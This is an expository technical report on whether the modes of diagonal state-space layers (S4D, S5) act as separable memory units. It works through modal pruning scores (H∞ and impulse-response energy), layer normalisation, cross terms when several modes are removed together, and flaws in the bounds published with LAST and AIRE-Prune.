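# Pruning and order reduction of state-space modes as evidence about separable memory units

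## What is a mode, and when would it count as a separate memory unit?

A state-space layer is a building block of neural networks that process sequences, such as text, audio or the pixels of an image read one after another. At each step, the layer takes in a new input, updates a list of stored numbers called the state, and computes an output from that state. The state has a fixed size, so whatever the layer keeps from a long input must fit in it. Control engineers use the same equations to model circuits and power systems, and much of the vocabulary used for state-space layers comes from their field.

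S4, a layer that Albert Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, made the approach competitive on long sequences, but its state matrix (the table of numbers that determines how the stored values affect the next step) had a complicated structure. *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (Gupta, Gu and Berant, 2022) showed that a purely diagonal matrix could work as well. In a diagonal layer, the state splits into components that do not interact, called modes. Since 2024, several groups have deleted large shares of the modes from trained networks, often with little loss of accuracy. A natural interpretation is that modes are separate memory units, some in use and some idle. Whether the experiments support this depends on which of at least three meanings of "separate" is used.

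### The recurrence and its poles

A layer with a fixed diagonal state matrix Λ computes

x(k+1) = Λx(k) + Bu(k),  y(k) = Cx(k),

where u(k) is the input at step k, x(k) the state and y(k) the output. Many versions add a term Du(k) that passes the current input straight to the output; it stores nothing, so it plays no part in what follows. Because Λ has entries only on its diagonal, each component of the state follows its own small equation:

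xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢxᵢ(k) + bᵢu(k).

No other component appears in it. The number λᵢ is the mode's pole, bᵢ holds its input weights (how strongly it takes in each input channel), and cᵢ holds its output weights.

Each step multiplies the stored value by the pole λᵢ, so after j steps an input is scaled by λᵢʲ, and the size of the pole determines how fast it fades. A mode with a pole of 0.5 retains about 0.1% of an input after ten steps, while a mode with a pole of 0.99 retains about 90%. The input drops below 1% after 7 steps in the first mode and after 459 in the second. With a pole of size 1 or more, the input would never fade and the state could grow without limit, so S4D and S5, the two diagonal layers that most pruning experiments use, restrict training to poles of size less than 1.

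Poles can also be complex numbers, with a size r and an angle θ. Each step then rotates the stored value by θ and shrinks it. An old input's contribution therefore swings between positive and negative as it fades, completing one cycle every 2π/θ steps (100 steps when θ = π/50). Such a mode responds most to inputs that vary at about its frequency.

A pole's size and angle affect learning differently. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) trained a diagonal recurrent network on Path-X, the longest task in the Long Range Arena (a benchmark of six classification tasks on sequences of 1,024 to about 16,000 steps). Holding information for long enough was necessary but not sufficient to learn the task. When the researchers drew the starting angles from the whole circle, the network never got past chance on the test set, although its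 poles were close enough to 1 in size to hold information for thousands of steps. The same design reached 94.2% when they drew the starting angles from between 0 and π/10. They attribute the earlier failure to most modes picking up local oscillations unrelated to the task.

S4D and S5 learn a continuous-time value a and a step size Δ, and set λ = exp(aΔ). The same a can therefore produce quite different poles depending on Δ, as *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) emphasises. One of the standard initializations for S4D, from *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), is a = −1/2 + iπn for the n-th mode, with Δ between 0.001 and 0.1. An input then takes about 1,400 steps to fade by half at Δ = 0.001 and about 14 steps at Δ = 0.1. The modes within one channel share a single Δ, so at the start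 of training they all fade equally fast and differ only in frequency, and any difference in memory length between them has to come from training.

### The output as a sum

Unrolling the recurrence from an empty state gives the output as

y(k) = Σᵢ cᵢ Σⱼ λᵢʲ bᵢ u(k−1−j).

The outer sum runs over modes and the inner one over past inputs. The layer's output is exactly the sum of one term per mode. Gu and colleagues use this fact to compute S4D's convolution kernel, the list of weights that the layer gives to inputs of each age. Mode i adds cᵢλᵢʲbᵢ to the weight at age j.

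The networks take in and put out real numbers, so their complex poles always come in conjugate pairs, r·e^(iθ) and r·e^(−iθ). The imaginary parts of the two terms cancel, leaving a real, fading cosine, 2|cb|·rʲ·cos(jθ + φ), where φ is the angle of cb. Implementations usually store one member of each pair and double the real part of its term. The pair behaves as one oscillator, so it makes little sense to delete half of it. *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models* (Gwak, Moon and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each pair once, and this report also counts a complex mode and its conjugate as one unit.

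A layer's design determines which channels, the parallel streams of numbers that run through the network, each mode reads and writes. An S4D layer is multi-SISO (many single-input, single-output systems side by side). Each channel has its own set of modes, which read and write only that channel, and a separate step then mixes the channels. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduced S5, a MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) layer in which all channels share one set of modes. Each mode reads a weighted combination of all the channels, given by the row bᵢ, and writes to them in the proportions given by the column cᵢ. At age j it therefore contributes the matrix cᵢλᵢʲbᵢ, which has rank one because the mode reads along a single direction in channel space and writes along a single direction.

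A multi-SISO layer can be written as a MIMO layer in which most weights are zero, but it usually has many more modes. With 128 channels and, say, 32 modes for each, a multi-SISO layer has 4,096 modes, while Smith and colleagues designed S5, a MIMO layer, to work with far fewer. Using fewer modes does not seem to reduce accuracy much. Their S5 averaged 87.5% on the Long Range Arena, against 84.9% for a version of S4D. When Orvieto and colleagues retrained both layers, S4D scored higher than S5 on Path-X (97.5% to 96.0%) but lower on Pathfinder, a shorter task of the same family (94.2% to 95.7%).

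### Why a mode comes out cleanly

Deleting mode i means removing λᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ. The equations of the remaining modes do not contain xᵢ, so given the same input those modes run exactly as before, and the layer's output loses only mode i's term.

Most other ways of cutting up the state lack this property. Take the two modes with poles 0.5 and 0.99 again and describe the state by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂. These two numbers hold the same information as x₁ and x₂. Leaving the input aside, they evolve as

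s(k+1) = 0.745·s(k) − 0.245·d(k),
d(k+1) = −0.245·s(k) + 0.745·d(k).

Deleting d changes the sum s, which the deletion was supposed to leave alone. The sum loses a term it depended on and decays at a rate of 0.745 per step, which neither original mode had. The same happens for any direction in the state that mixes modes with different poles.

If the two poles were equal, the cross-coefficient (half the difference between the poles) would be zero, and s and d would evolve as independently as x₁ and x₂. So the modes are a special way of dividing the state only to the extent that their poles differ. Two modes at 0.990 and 0.991 are formally distinct, but over a few dozen steps almost any mixture of them would serve as well. Equal or nearly equal poles can occur in S5, where Smith and colleagues describe an initialization that repeats the same block of continuous-time values several times. They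 also let every mode learn its own Δ, which can make the copies' poles differ.

When the poles differ, the modes do not depend on the coordinates used to write the layer down. Gu and colleagues recall the classical result that a change of coordinates leaves a system's input-output map unchanged and that almost every state matrix becomes diagonal in suitable coordinates, so diagonalising any equivalent dense system would recover the same poles. However, Gupta and colleagues mention in a footnote that the diagonal version can need much larger weights than the system it reproduces. Large terms that add up to a modest output must mostly cancel, and this overlap between modes matters when one removes several together.

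Even with distinct poles, a mode's input and output weights are not uniquely determined. Multiplying the input weights by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 makes the stored value ten times larger but leaves the output unchanged, because the weights affect the output only through their product. Gupta and colleagues trained that product directly, as a single number per mode. This rescaling would change a measure of importance that uses the input weights alone or the typical size of the stored value. It would not change one that uses the product together with the pole, as the norm-based scores behind most pruning methods do.

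The size of a mode's stored value is also misleading because it tends to be larger when the mode decays more slowly. Orvieto and colleagues calculate that under random input of unit variance, with an input weight of 1, the variance of the stored value settles at 1/(1 − |λ|²), which is about 1.3 for a pole of 0.5 and about 50 for a pole of 0.99. The slow mode therefore looks far more active, even if its output weight is nearly zero and nothing downstream uses it.

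### Three senses of separate

Three claims about modes are easily confused. The first is that modes evolve independently, meaning that no mode's next value depends on another's current value. The second is that the layer's output is the sum of the modes' individual terms. Both hold by construction for a fixed diagonal linear layer, trained or untrained. The third is that modes carry separable functions, meaning that removing one mode or a small group breaks some behaviour of the network and leaves others intact. Whether this third claim is true does not follow from the algebra and has to be tested on a trained network.

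Two modes can evolve independently and add their outputs, yet perform a function that neither performs alone. Suppose one mode has the pole 0.9 and the weight product +1, and another has the pole 0.8 and the weight product −1. Together they weight an input of age j by 0.9ʲ − 0.8ʲ. This is zero for the newest input, peaks at six steps and then fades, so the layer responds most to what happened about six steps ago. Deleting either mode leaves a plain exponential, which weights the newest input most. One could still call this pair a small group, but the definition would start to fail if sixty modes combined in this way.

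S4D starts out closer to the sixty-mode case. Its original initialisation approximates S4's HiPPO matrix, whose designers wanted the state to summarise the input's history as coefficients of a series of polynomials. The lowest coefficient is roughly a running average of recent input. In diagonal coordinates, each coefficient is a mixture of many modes, so the quantities with a clear meaning are spread across modes, and a single mode is a damped wave. Training could change this, but Gu and colleagues found that training the poles and input weights sometimes makes little difference. On CIFAR images read pixel by pixel, one version of S4D reached 85.0% accuracy with both frozen at their starting values and 85.8% with both trained. On spoken-word recognition, freezing them lowered accuracy by 14 points. So at least on the image task, a mode's pole reflects the designer's formula more than anything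 the network learned about images.

The rest of the network makes modes even harder to separate. The linear layer's output passes through a nonlinear function, so the modes' contributions no longer simply add. Suppose the function is a rectifier, which turns every negative number into zero, and two modes contribute −3 and +2 at some step. The output is zero. Removing the +2 leaves it at zero, but removing the −3 raises it to 2, so the effect of removing one mode depends on the other's contribution. The changed output then feeds the next layer, where it can change the value of every mode. Removing a mode therefore leaves the others unchanged only within a single layer whose input is held fixed.

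The pruning literature does not always distinguish these claims. Gwak and colleagues found that S4D tolerated somewhat less pruning than S5 and suggested that this was because S4D assigns specific modes to specific channels, so that each state "is given a certain role". But many modes share each channel, and the mixing step then combines that channel with the others, so the assignment doesn't show whether any one mode does a job of its own. Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, make a more limited claim, that their ranking separates important modes from unimportant ones. This could be true even if the important modes all work together on everything. When a layer's weights change with the input, as in Mamba, the output can still be an exact sum over modes while the modes that dominate it change from one text to the next, as Bhattacharya (2026) reports in *An Exact Instrument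 for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*.

The poles give the functional claim limited support. A mode with a pole of 0.5 retains less than one part in 10³⁰ of an input after 100 steps, so no behaviour that requires a layer to hold an input that long can depend on that mode for the storage. Some division of labour by memory length is therefore likely between fast and slow modes as groups. But the poles only show which functions a mode cannot have. A layer trained on long sequences may have dozens of modes with poles near 1, all able to hold the same distant input, and their poles do not show whether any one of them has a task that the others could not take over. Testing this would require removing the mode in question and measuring several behaviours of the network, because a single accuracy figure cannot show one behaviour failing while the others survive.

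## How do system norms score a single mode?

Removing modes one at a time is slow when there are many of them. The S4D network that Gwak and colleagues trained on Path-X has six layers of 256 channels with 64 state components each, or 98,304 components in total. Counting each conjugate pair as one mode gives about 49,000 modes. Researchers therefore rank modes by a score computed from the trained weights and delete the lowest-ranked ones.

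The formulas come from modal truncation, an older method for shrinking models of physical systems. As Vuillemin, Maillard and Poussot-Vassal (2020) describe it in *Optimal Modal Truncation*, an engineer writes the system as a sum of one term per pole, then drops some of the terms. The method is generally not the most accurate way to shrink a system, but engineers like it because it is simple and leaves the remaining poles, which often have a physical meaning, unchanged.

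Choosing which modes to keep is difficult. One test model has 135 conjugate pairs, and there are more than 100 million ways to keep five of them. The usual shortcut is to score each mode separately and keep the highest scorers. The score is based on a norm, a single number for how strongly a system responds to its input, and different norms can favour different modes.

### The worst single frequency

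Suppose a mode receives a steady oscillation at frequency θ, in radians per step. Its output settles into an oscillation at the same frequency, multiplied by a gain of

‖cᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖ / |e^(iθ) − λᵢ|,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a weight vector. The denominator is the distance from the pole to a point on the unit circle. It is smallest, at 1 − |λᵢ|, when the input oscillates at the pole's own frequency. The largest possible gain is therefore ‖cᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖/(1 − |λᵢ|), which is the mode's H∞ norm. Gwak and colleagues' pruning method, LAST (layer-adaptive state pruning), starts from its square:

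‖cᵢ‖²‖bᵢ‖² / (1 − |λᵢ|)².

The score uses the squared norm because it measures damage in energy, the sum of a signal's squared values over time. A signal's energy is the total of its energies at each frequency, and the mode multiplies each of these by at most the squared norm. The energy of the mode's output therefore cannot exceed the score times the energy of the input. Deleting one mode subtracts only its own term from the linear output, so the same bound applies to the error this causes there. For a conjugate pair, the formula gives the gain of one member, and the pair's true peak gain can be up to twice as high if its frequency is close to zero.

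An input comes near this limit only if it is a long oscillation at the mode's resonant frequency and, in a MIMO layer, also lies along the mode's reading direction. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* describes each mode as a filter whose resonant peak is narrower when the mode decays more slowly. The squared gain falls to half its peak value about 0.01 radians from the peak for a pole of magnitude 0.99 (about 0.3% of the range from 0 to π), and about 0.72 radians from it for a pole of magnitude 0.5.

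### White noise

AIRE-Prune, the method of Padhy and colleagues, scores a mode by its impulse-response energy. The mode receives a single unit input and then nothing, and the score is the sum of its squared outputs. After j steps the squared response is ‖cᵢ‖²‖bᵢ‖²|λᵢ|²ʲ. Summing this geometric series over all j gives

‖cᵢ‖²‖bᵢ‖² / (1 − |λᵢ|²).

The same number is the long-run variance of the mode's output when the input is white noise, independent across steps and channels, with unit variance. Orvieto and colleagues derived the factor 1/(1 − |λ|²) for the variance of the stored value, but this score also includes the output weights.

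White noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so AIRE-Prune's score is the average of the squared gain over frequency, while LAST's is the maximum. The maximum is (1 + |λ|)/(1 − |λ|) times the average, which is 3 times for a pole of size 0.5 and 199 times for one of size 0.99. Both scores therefore rank modes with poles of the same size in the same order, as in each channel of an untrained S4D layer, where all modes fade equally fast. Padhy and colleagues prefer the average because a task may rarely excite a mode at the frequency where its gain is highest.

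### A case where the rankings reverse

Suppose mode A has a weight product of 0.05 and a pole of 0.99, and mode B has a weight product of 1 and a pole of 0.5. LAST's H∞ scores are 0.05²/0.01² = 25 for A and 1²/0.5² = 4 for B. The energies are 0.05²/0.0199 ≈ 0.13 for A and 1²/0.75 ≈ 1.33 for B. Pruning the lower-scoring mode therefore removes B under the H∞ score and A under the energy score.

The outputs under three inputs show why:

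| Input | Size of A's output | Size of B's output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| White noise of variance 1 (standard deviation of output) | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 0.025 | 0.67 |

Mode A produces the larger output only when the input cycles less than about once every 270 steps. Both rankings are right for the input they assume, and the weights alone are not enough to determine which is right for a given task. Control engineers have the same problem. Vuillemin and colleagues built a system from four parts and asked which single part to keep. The best choice was a different part under each of four norms: total energy, energy below a chosen frequency, energy in the first 0.2 seconds, and worst-case gain.

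Real inputs are usually neither white noise nor a single frequency. Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be similar, and an image read row by row nearly repeats itself at the length of a row. In *Uncovering the Spectral Bias*, S4D layers trained on 32 × 32 CIFAR images learned kernels with peaks 32 steps, or one row, apart. A score fitted to such data would weight a mode's squared gain at each frequency by the energy of the layer's inputs at that frequency. LAST and AIRE-Prune instead compute their scores from the trained weights alone, which saves compute but leaves their assumptions about the input untested.

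Both formulas also assume an infinitely long sequence. S4D's slowest starting poles have magnitude about 0.9995. Over the 1,024 steps of a grey-scale CIFAR image, such a mode releases about 64% of its impulse-response energy, and a real mode of that magnitude reaches about 40% of its steady-state output under a constant input. Padhy and colleagues derive the finite-length version, which multiplies the energy by 1 − |λ|²ᵀ for a sequence of T steps, but then let T go to infinity. For short sequences, both scores overrate slow modes, the H∞ score more so.

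### Why weight magnitude misleads

Researchers often prune ordinary neural networks by deleting the smallest weights. Gwak and colleagues tested the equivalent for modes as a baseline, scoring each mode by |λᵢ|‖bᵢ‖‖cᵢ‖. Moving a pole from 0.5 to 0.99 roughly doubles this score but raises the mode's peak gain fifty-fold, because the slow mode keeps adding new input to what it already holds. The size of the mode's weights does not reflect this accumulation.

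The step size Δ makes the problem worse. S4D and S5 learn continuous-time weights, and converting them to per-step weights shrinks the input weight roughly in proportion to Δ. For example, two modes with a continuous-time value of −1/2 and weights of 1, but with Δ = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, have poles of 0.9995 and 0.951 and per-step input weights of about 0.001 and 0.098. By magnitude, the slower mode (Δ = 0.001) scores about 93 times lower. Yet both have a peak gain of exactly 2, because the slower mode takes in less at each step but accumulates it for proportionally longer. Under white noise, the slower mode's output is about 10 times smaller. Magnitude therefore penalises long memory far more than either norm does. This fits Gwak and colleagues' results on S5, where pruning every layer equally by magnitude lost about five times as much accuracy as pruning by H∞ score.

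The same conversion also lowers the scores of modes that oscillate quickly. Neither norm's formula includes the pole's angle, but the per-step input weight shrinks when the continuous-time value has a large imaginary part. In one layer of an S5 network trained on Path-X, Gwak and colleagues found that the modes LAST pruned first tended to decay or oscillate quickly. This pattern is partly a result of how the score is computed, so it is weak evidence that the task had no use for fast oscillations.

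### Comparing modes in different layers

Either score ranks the modes within a layer. To decide how many modes to remove from each layer, Gwak and colleagues put the scores on a common scale, and Padhy and colleagues apply the same procedure to their energies.

Suppose a layer has three modes with scores of 25, 4 and 1. The procedure sorts the scores from largest to smallest and divides each by the sum of itself and the scores before it, which gives 25/25 = 1, 4/29 ≈ 0.14 and 1/30 ≈ 0.03. It then pools the normalised scores from every layer and sets one threshold that keeps the desired number of modes across the network. A threshold of 0.1 keeps two modes in this layer. A second layer with scores of 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 has the same normalised scores, so it also keeps two. A cutoff of 2 on the raw scores would keep two modes in the first layer and none in the second.

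The running sum reflects the order of deletion. If the weakest mode is always deleted first, then by the time a given mode is due for deletion, the layer contains only that mode and the stronger ones. Normalised scores always fall from the strongest mode to the weakest, so any modes the threshold removes are the weakest in the layer. The strongest mode scores 1, so every layer should keep at least one mode. Padhy and colleagues nevertheless report that their method can delete entire layers. Their formula allows this only if a layer's energies are tiny compared with the small constant added to the denominator.

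If a hundred modes have identical scores, the procedure normalises them to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, and a threshold of 0.02 keeps fifty. It also keeps fifty if there are two hundred identical modes. The choice of which fifty is arbitrary, so a low normalised score does not show that a mode is weaker than the ones kept.

In Gwak and colleagues' S5 model for Path-X, layers 5 and 6 had lower raw H∞ scores overall than every other layer except layer 1. Once the pruning ratio reached 40%, a single threshold on the raw scores removed too many modes from these two layers, and accuracy fell sharply. Normalising the scores protected these layers and removed more modes from layer 1, where it spread the scores further apart and revealed many weak modes. Raw scores obscured this difference between the layers because a layer's overall scale is partly arbitrary. If a layer's output shrinks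 tenfold and the next operation multiplies it by ten, the network computes the same thing, but every raw score in that layer falls a hundredfold.

A low scale can also mean that a layer contributes little. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias* reports an H∞ norm for each of the 512 channel systems in a four-layer S4D network on CIFAR. Only first-layer systems within a narrow range of step sizes had non-negligible norms. When the researchers retrained the network with the later state-space layers replaced by identity mappings, it lost little accuracy. This suggests that normalising can protect modes in layers that contribute little. It does not prove that the later layers contributed nothing in the original network, because retraining lets the first layer compensate for their removal.

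### LAST's model-level bound

Gwak and colleagues justify the normalisation with a bound on how much deleting one mode can change the output of the whole network. They treat the network as a plain chain in which each linear layer feeds an activation function and then the next layer. Write Gₖ for layer k with its remaining modes and gᵢ for the mode to delete from layer l, and let all norms be H∞ norms. The layers before l can multiply the input's energy by at most their squared norms. Deleting the mode then creates an error of at most ‖gᵢ‖² times the energy that reaches layer l, and the later layers can multiply this error by at most their own squared norms. Every layer's norm appears in the product except that of layer l, so

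output error ≤ (‖gᵢ‖² / ‖Gₗ‖²) · ‖G₁‖²‖G₂‖²···‖G_L‖² · input energy.

The long product is the same whichever mode is removed next, so only the fraction affects the ranking. In the denominator, LAST replaces the layer's true squared norm with the running sum of the individual modes' scores. This sum can be larger or smaller than the true value because the modes' outputs overlap. The bound covers only one deletion at a time, so errors from joint removal need separate treatment.

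The networks that Gwak and colleagues pruned have parts that this chain leaves out. Some of these would change the size of the bound but not the ranking, because they add the same factor for every candidate mode. Gwak and colleagues assume that GELU, a common smooth activation function, never enlarges a difference, but its slope reaches about 1.13. Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number at test time, and the step that mixes S4D's channels has a fixed maximum gain. However, the score ignores how much the mixing step uses each channel, so a mode that writes to a barely used channel keeps its full score.

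Layer normalisation, which the S4D models for CIFAR used, is a bigger problem for the bound. It divides each vector by its own spread, so no fixed gain limits how much a small error can grow when the spread is small.

Residual connections change the ranking. Standard S4D and S5 networks add each layer's input to its output, so a layer can enlarge a signal by a factor of up to 1 + ‖Gₖ‖ instead of ‖Gₖ‖. Repeating the derivation with this factor gives the fraction ‖gᵢ‖²/(1 + ‖Gₗ‖)². For two layers with norms of 0.1 and 10, the denominators are 0.01 and 100 without residual connections, and 1.21 and 121 with them. The two versions nearly agree for the high-gain layer, but for the low-gain layer the residual denominator is close to 1, so the fraction is close to the raw score that normalising was meant to replace. The direct path D, which Gwak and colleagues omit from their proof for simplicity,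 has a similar effect because it carries signal through a layer without using any mode.

Padhy and colleagues announce a bound for networks with residual connections, but the bound they derive covers only a single layer. It therefore does not explain why normalising worked on Path-X, where the evidence for normalising is the accuracy that the pruned network kept.

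## Do the scores still hold when several modes are removed together?

At a 30% pruning ratio, an S5 layer with 128 modes loses about 38 of them, but each score describes the effect of deleting one mode alone. The sum of the 38 scores equals the effect of deleting those modes together only if their outputs neither reinforce nor cancel each other, and training doesn't guarantee that.

### The energy lost by a group

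Let P be the set of deleted modes. Given the same input, the layer's linear output loses exactly their terms, so the missing part of the impulse response after t steps is

E(t) = Σᵢ cᵢλᵢᵗbᵢ,

where i runs over P. The lost energy is the sum of the squared entries of E(t) over all t. Squaring the sum produces a term for every pair of modes, and over time each of these forms a geometric series with ratio λᵢλ̄ⱼ (the bar denotes the complex conjugate). The total is

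lost energy = Σᵢ Σⱼ (cⱼ*cᵢ)(bᵢbⱼ*) / (1 − λᵢλ̄ⱼ),

where i and j both run over P and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. When i = j, the term is the mode's own energy score. The others are the cross terms, which are positive when two outputs reinforce each other and negative when they cancel. Deleting 38 modes involves 38 scores and 703 pairs.

The numerator of a cross term depends on the weights. It is large when two modes read the channels in similar proportions and also write to them in similar proportions. The denominator depends on how similarly the two modes evolve. If the weights align perfectly, the size of the cross term relative to the two scores (divided by the square root of their product) is

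√((1 − |λᵢ|²)(1 − |λⱼ|²)) / |1 − λᵢλ̄ⱼ|.

This overlap equals 1 when the poles are equal and falls as they move apart, but it never reaches zero. It is 0.999 for poles of 0.90 and 0.89, and still 0.24 for poles of 0.5 and 0.99.

The formula counts the two members of a conjugate pair separately, so even a single oscillator has a cross term. For a pole of size 0.99 and angle π/50, this term is at most 16% of the sum of the two members' own energies. As the angle approaches zero, it can grow to 100%, which would double the oscillator's energy.

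### When adding up the scores is exact

Padhy and colleagues approximate a layer's energy by the sum of its modes' scores, which drops every cross term. According to one of their appendices, the sum is exact if the modes' contributions at each age, which are rank-one matrices, are orthogonal to each other. A later appendix writes the sum as an equality without this condition.

Modes in different channels of a multi-SISO layer meet the condition because both factors in the numerator are zero. In the S4D network for Path-X, more than 99% of the mode pairs in a layer are of this kind.

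Even before training, the scores of modes in one channel do not simply add. Within a channel the weights are single numbers, so they always align fully in size, and only the poles and the phases of the weights limit the cross term. With S4D's standard starting poles, the overlap formula gives about 0.30 for neighbouring frequencies and 0.16 for frequencies two apart, almost regardless of the step size. The phases of the weights determine whether these overlaps add or subtract energy.

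In a MIMO layer such as S5, any two modes can overlap. With random weights, the cross term for a typical pair would be below 1% of the scores, because it multiplies the inner product of the modes' reading directions by that of their writing directions, and two random directions in a 128-channel space have a typical inner product of about 0.09. Trained weights may not behave like random ones. The S5 model that Gwak and colleagues pruned on Path-X also starts from sixteen copies of one block of modes, and where two copies keep similar poles, their outputs differ only because their weights do.

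All of these figures assume white-noise input. Under a constant input, the modes with poles 0.5 and 0.99 both settle to constant outputs, and their overlap rises from 0.24 to 1. Slowly varying inputs therefore make slow and fast non-oscillating modes overlap more than the formula gives, so it helps to measure overlaps on real data, as Bhattacharya does for Mamba.

### Two modes with nearly the same pole

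Suppose a system with one input channel and one output channel has two modes, with poles 0.90 and 0.89 and weight products of +1 or −1. The peak gains are 1/0.10 = 10 and 1/0.11 ≈ 9.09, and the energies are 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26 and 1/0.2079 ≈ 4.81. The signs of the weight products do not affect these numbers, because both scores use only the size of the weights.

The effect of deleting the pair depends heavily on the signs:

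| | Weights +1 and −1 | Weights +1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two energies | 10.07 | 10.07 |
| Energy lost by deleting both | 0.023 | 20.12 |
| Sum of the two squared peak gains | 183 | 183 |
| Squared peak gain of the deleted pair | 0.83 | 364 |

When the two modes have opposite signs, the pair weights an input of age t by 0.9ᵗ − 0.89ᵗ, which never exceeds 0.04. Deleting both modes changes the peak gain by only 0.91, and the sum of their energy scores overstates the loss more than 400-fold. When the signs are equal, the sum is half the true loss.

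The cancelling pair also shows that deleting more modes can reduce the damage. Deleting only the 0.89 mode loses an energy of 4.81, but also deleting the 0.90 mode reduces the total loss to 0.023. Neither method can find this second deletion from the scores, because a mode's score stays the same after its partner is deleted.

Suppose the layer has a third mode, in its own channel, with a peak gain of 2. Its squared gain of 4 is far below the other two modes' 100 and 83, so ranking by H∞ score deletes it first. Deleting the other two together would remove two modes instead of one. The energy of the resulting output error would be at most 0.83 times the input energy, about a fifth of the worst case for deleting the third mode.

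Padhy and colleagues state their approximation for the drop in the layer's energy, which differs from the energy of the error because the drop also includes cross terms between the deleted modes and the surviving ones. If a layer consists of just the cancelling pair, its energy is 0.023. Deleting the 0.89 mode raises this to 5.26, whereas the approximation predicts a fall of 4.81. The score still exactly equals the energy of the error, which is 4.81.

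### The flaw in LAST's layer bound

Gwak and colleagues support LAST with a bound on joint removal within one layer. It states that the energy of the change at the layer's output, after the activation function, is at most

Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² · input energy,

where gᵢ is a deleted mode and the norms are H∞ norms. In the proof, they first use the activation function's limited slope to reduce the problem to the linear output, then write the lost output as a sum over the deleted modes. At that point they replace the energy of the sum with the sum of the energies and give "Triangle inequality" as the reason.

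By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Squaring that bound gives (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², but the proof keeps only a² + b², which the inequality does not justify. For the pair with equal signs, the missing 2ab is about 182, half of the total.

A counterexample confirms that the bound itself fails, not only its proof. If a layer containing only this pair receives a constant input of 1 for 100 steps, the input energy is 100, so the bound on the error energy is about 18,300. Removing both modes removes the pair's entire output, which has an energy of about 31,700 over those steps. The GELU activation hardly changes this, because it passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged.

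The correct bound uses the square of the summed norms,

(Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖)² · input energy,

which allows about 36,400 in this example. Gwak and colleagues come close to it at the end of their own proof, where they compare their result with the classical bound for modal truncation. That classical bound adds unsquared norms and is valid. For m deleted modes, the correct bound can be up to m times larger than theirs, and it reaches this factor when all the norms are equal. For 38 equal modes, it is 38 times larger.

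Within a layer, the error does not change which modes the method deletes, because for a fixed number of deletions, removing the modes with the smallest norms minimises both the sum of squares and the square of the sum. But the guarantee becomes much weaker, especially for large groups of weak modes, the kind that pruning removes.

The comparison between layers is more vulnerable to error. The bound for the whole network covers single deletions, so it doesn't use the invalid step, but LAST replaces the layer's true squared norm with a running sum that ignores the cross terms. In a layer made of the cancelling pair, the true ratio for the weaker mode is 82.6/0.826 = 100, while its LAST score is 82.6/182.6 ≈ 0.45. With equal signs the true ratio is 0.23 and the score is still 0.45, so LAST doesn't distinguish the two layers. Squared bounds on successive deletions also can't simply be added.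 The total error is at most the sum of the errors of the individual steps, so one has to add the square roots of the bounds and then square the result.

The proof also assumes that GELU never enlarges a difference between inputs, but GELU's slope can exceed 1. GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density. The slope peaks at x = √2, where it is 0.921 + 0.208 ≈ 1.129. Multiplying the layer bound by 1.129² ≈ 1.27 corrects the error, which amounts to a factor of at most about 4.3 across six layers. This correction is small compared with the missing cross terms.

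### AIRE-Prune's certificate

Padhy and colleagues also derive a worst-case guarantee for their method, which they call a certificate. It limits the H∞ norm of everything deleted from one layer, and it begins with the triangle inequality for unsquared norms, so its treatment of groups is valid. They then express each mode's peak gain through its energy score Eᵢ:

‖gᵢ‖ = √Eᵢ · √((1 + |λᵢ|)/(1 − |λᵢ|)).

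To simplify the sum, they replace each mode's own second factor with κ, the largest such factor among the deleted modes. The certificate is then

‖Σᵢ gᵢ‖ ≤ κ · min{ Σᵢ √Eᵢ , √(m · Σᵢ Eᵢ) }.

For the poles 0.90 and 0.89, κ is 4.36 and the certificate is about 19.6. The true peak gain of the deleted pair is 19.09 with equal signs and 0.91 with opposite signs. The certificate holds in both cases because it is computed for the worst case of the cross terms, in which all the deleted modes reinforce each other at the same frequency. It doesn't depend on whether they actually do, so for the cancelling pair it is about 21 times too large.

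The minimum is always the first of its two expressions, because Padhy and colleagues derive the second from the first using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which can only increase the value. They mistakenly write that either expression can be the smaller one, depending on how the energy is spread over the deleted modes.

The AIRE-Prune paper's claim that its certificate can be tighter than LAST's bound for large groups of weak modes fails for a similar reason. The comparison uses the valid form of LAST's bound, a sum of unsquared norms. The certificate starts from the same sum and replaces each mode's factor with the largest one in the group, so it is always at least as large. It becomes much looser when a group contains both fast and slow modes. For example, a deleted mode with a pole of 0.5 has a factor of 1.7, which becomes 14.1 if the group also contains a mode with a pole of 0.99. This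 doesn't affect how well AIRE-Prune ranks modes, because the method doesn't use the certificate to choose them.

### What a score implies about a group

The cross terms are not hard to compute. For an S5 layer with 128 modes, they require the output weights and a 128 × 128 table of the numbers bᵢbⱼ*/(1 − λᵢλ̄ⱼ), which control engineers call a Gramian. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error*, use Gramians to calculate the exact energy error between a layer and its reduced version over a finite sequence. Their layers resemble S5 layers with a squaring activation. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) describes a method that computes Gramians repeatedly during training, with a separate formula for diagonal layers.

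Sakamoto and Sato also prove that the error at the network's output is at most a weighted sum of the layers' unsquared errors, even with residual connections and layer normalisation. Using this bound, they cut about 60% of a network's parameters on a film-review classification task while maintaining its performance, without retraining. This result does not isolate the value of the cross terms, because their method also re-optimises the weights of the reduced layers. Knowing the exact loss for any group also doesn't settle which group to choose, since the best group of 38 need not contain the best group of 37.

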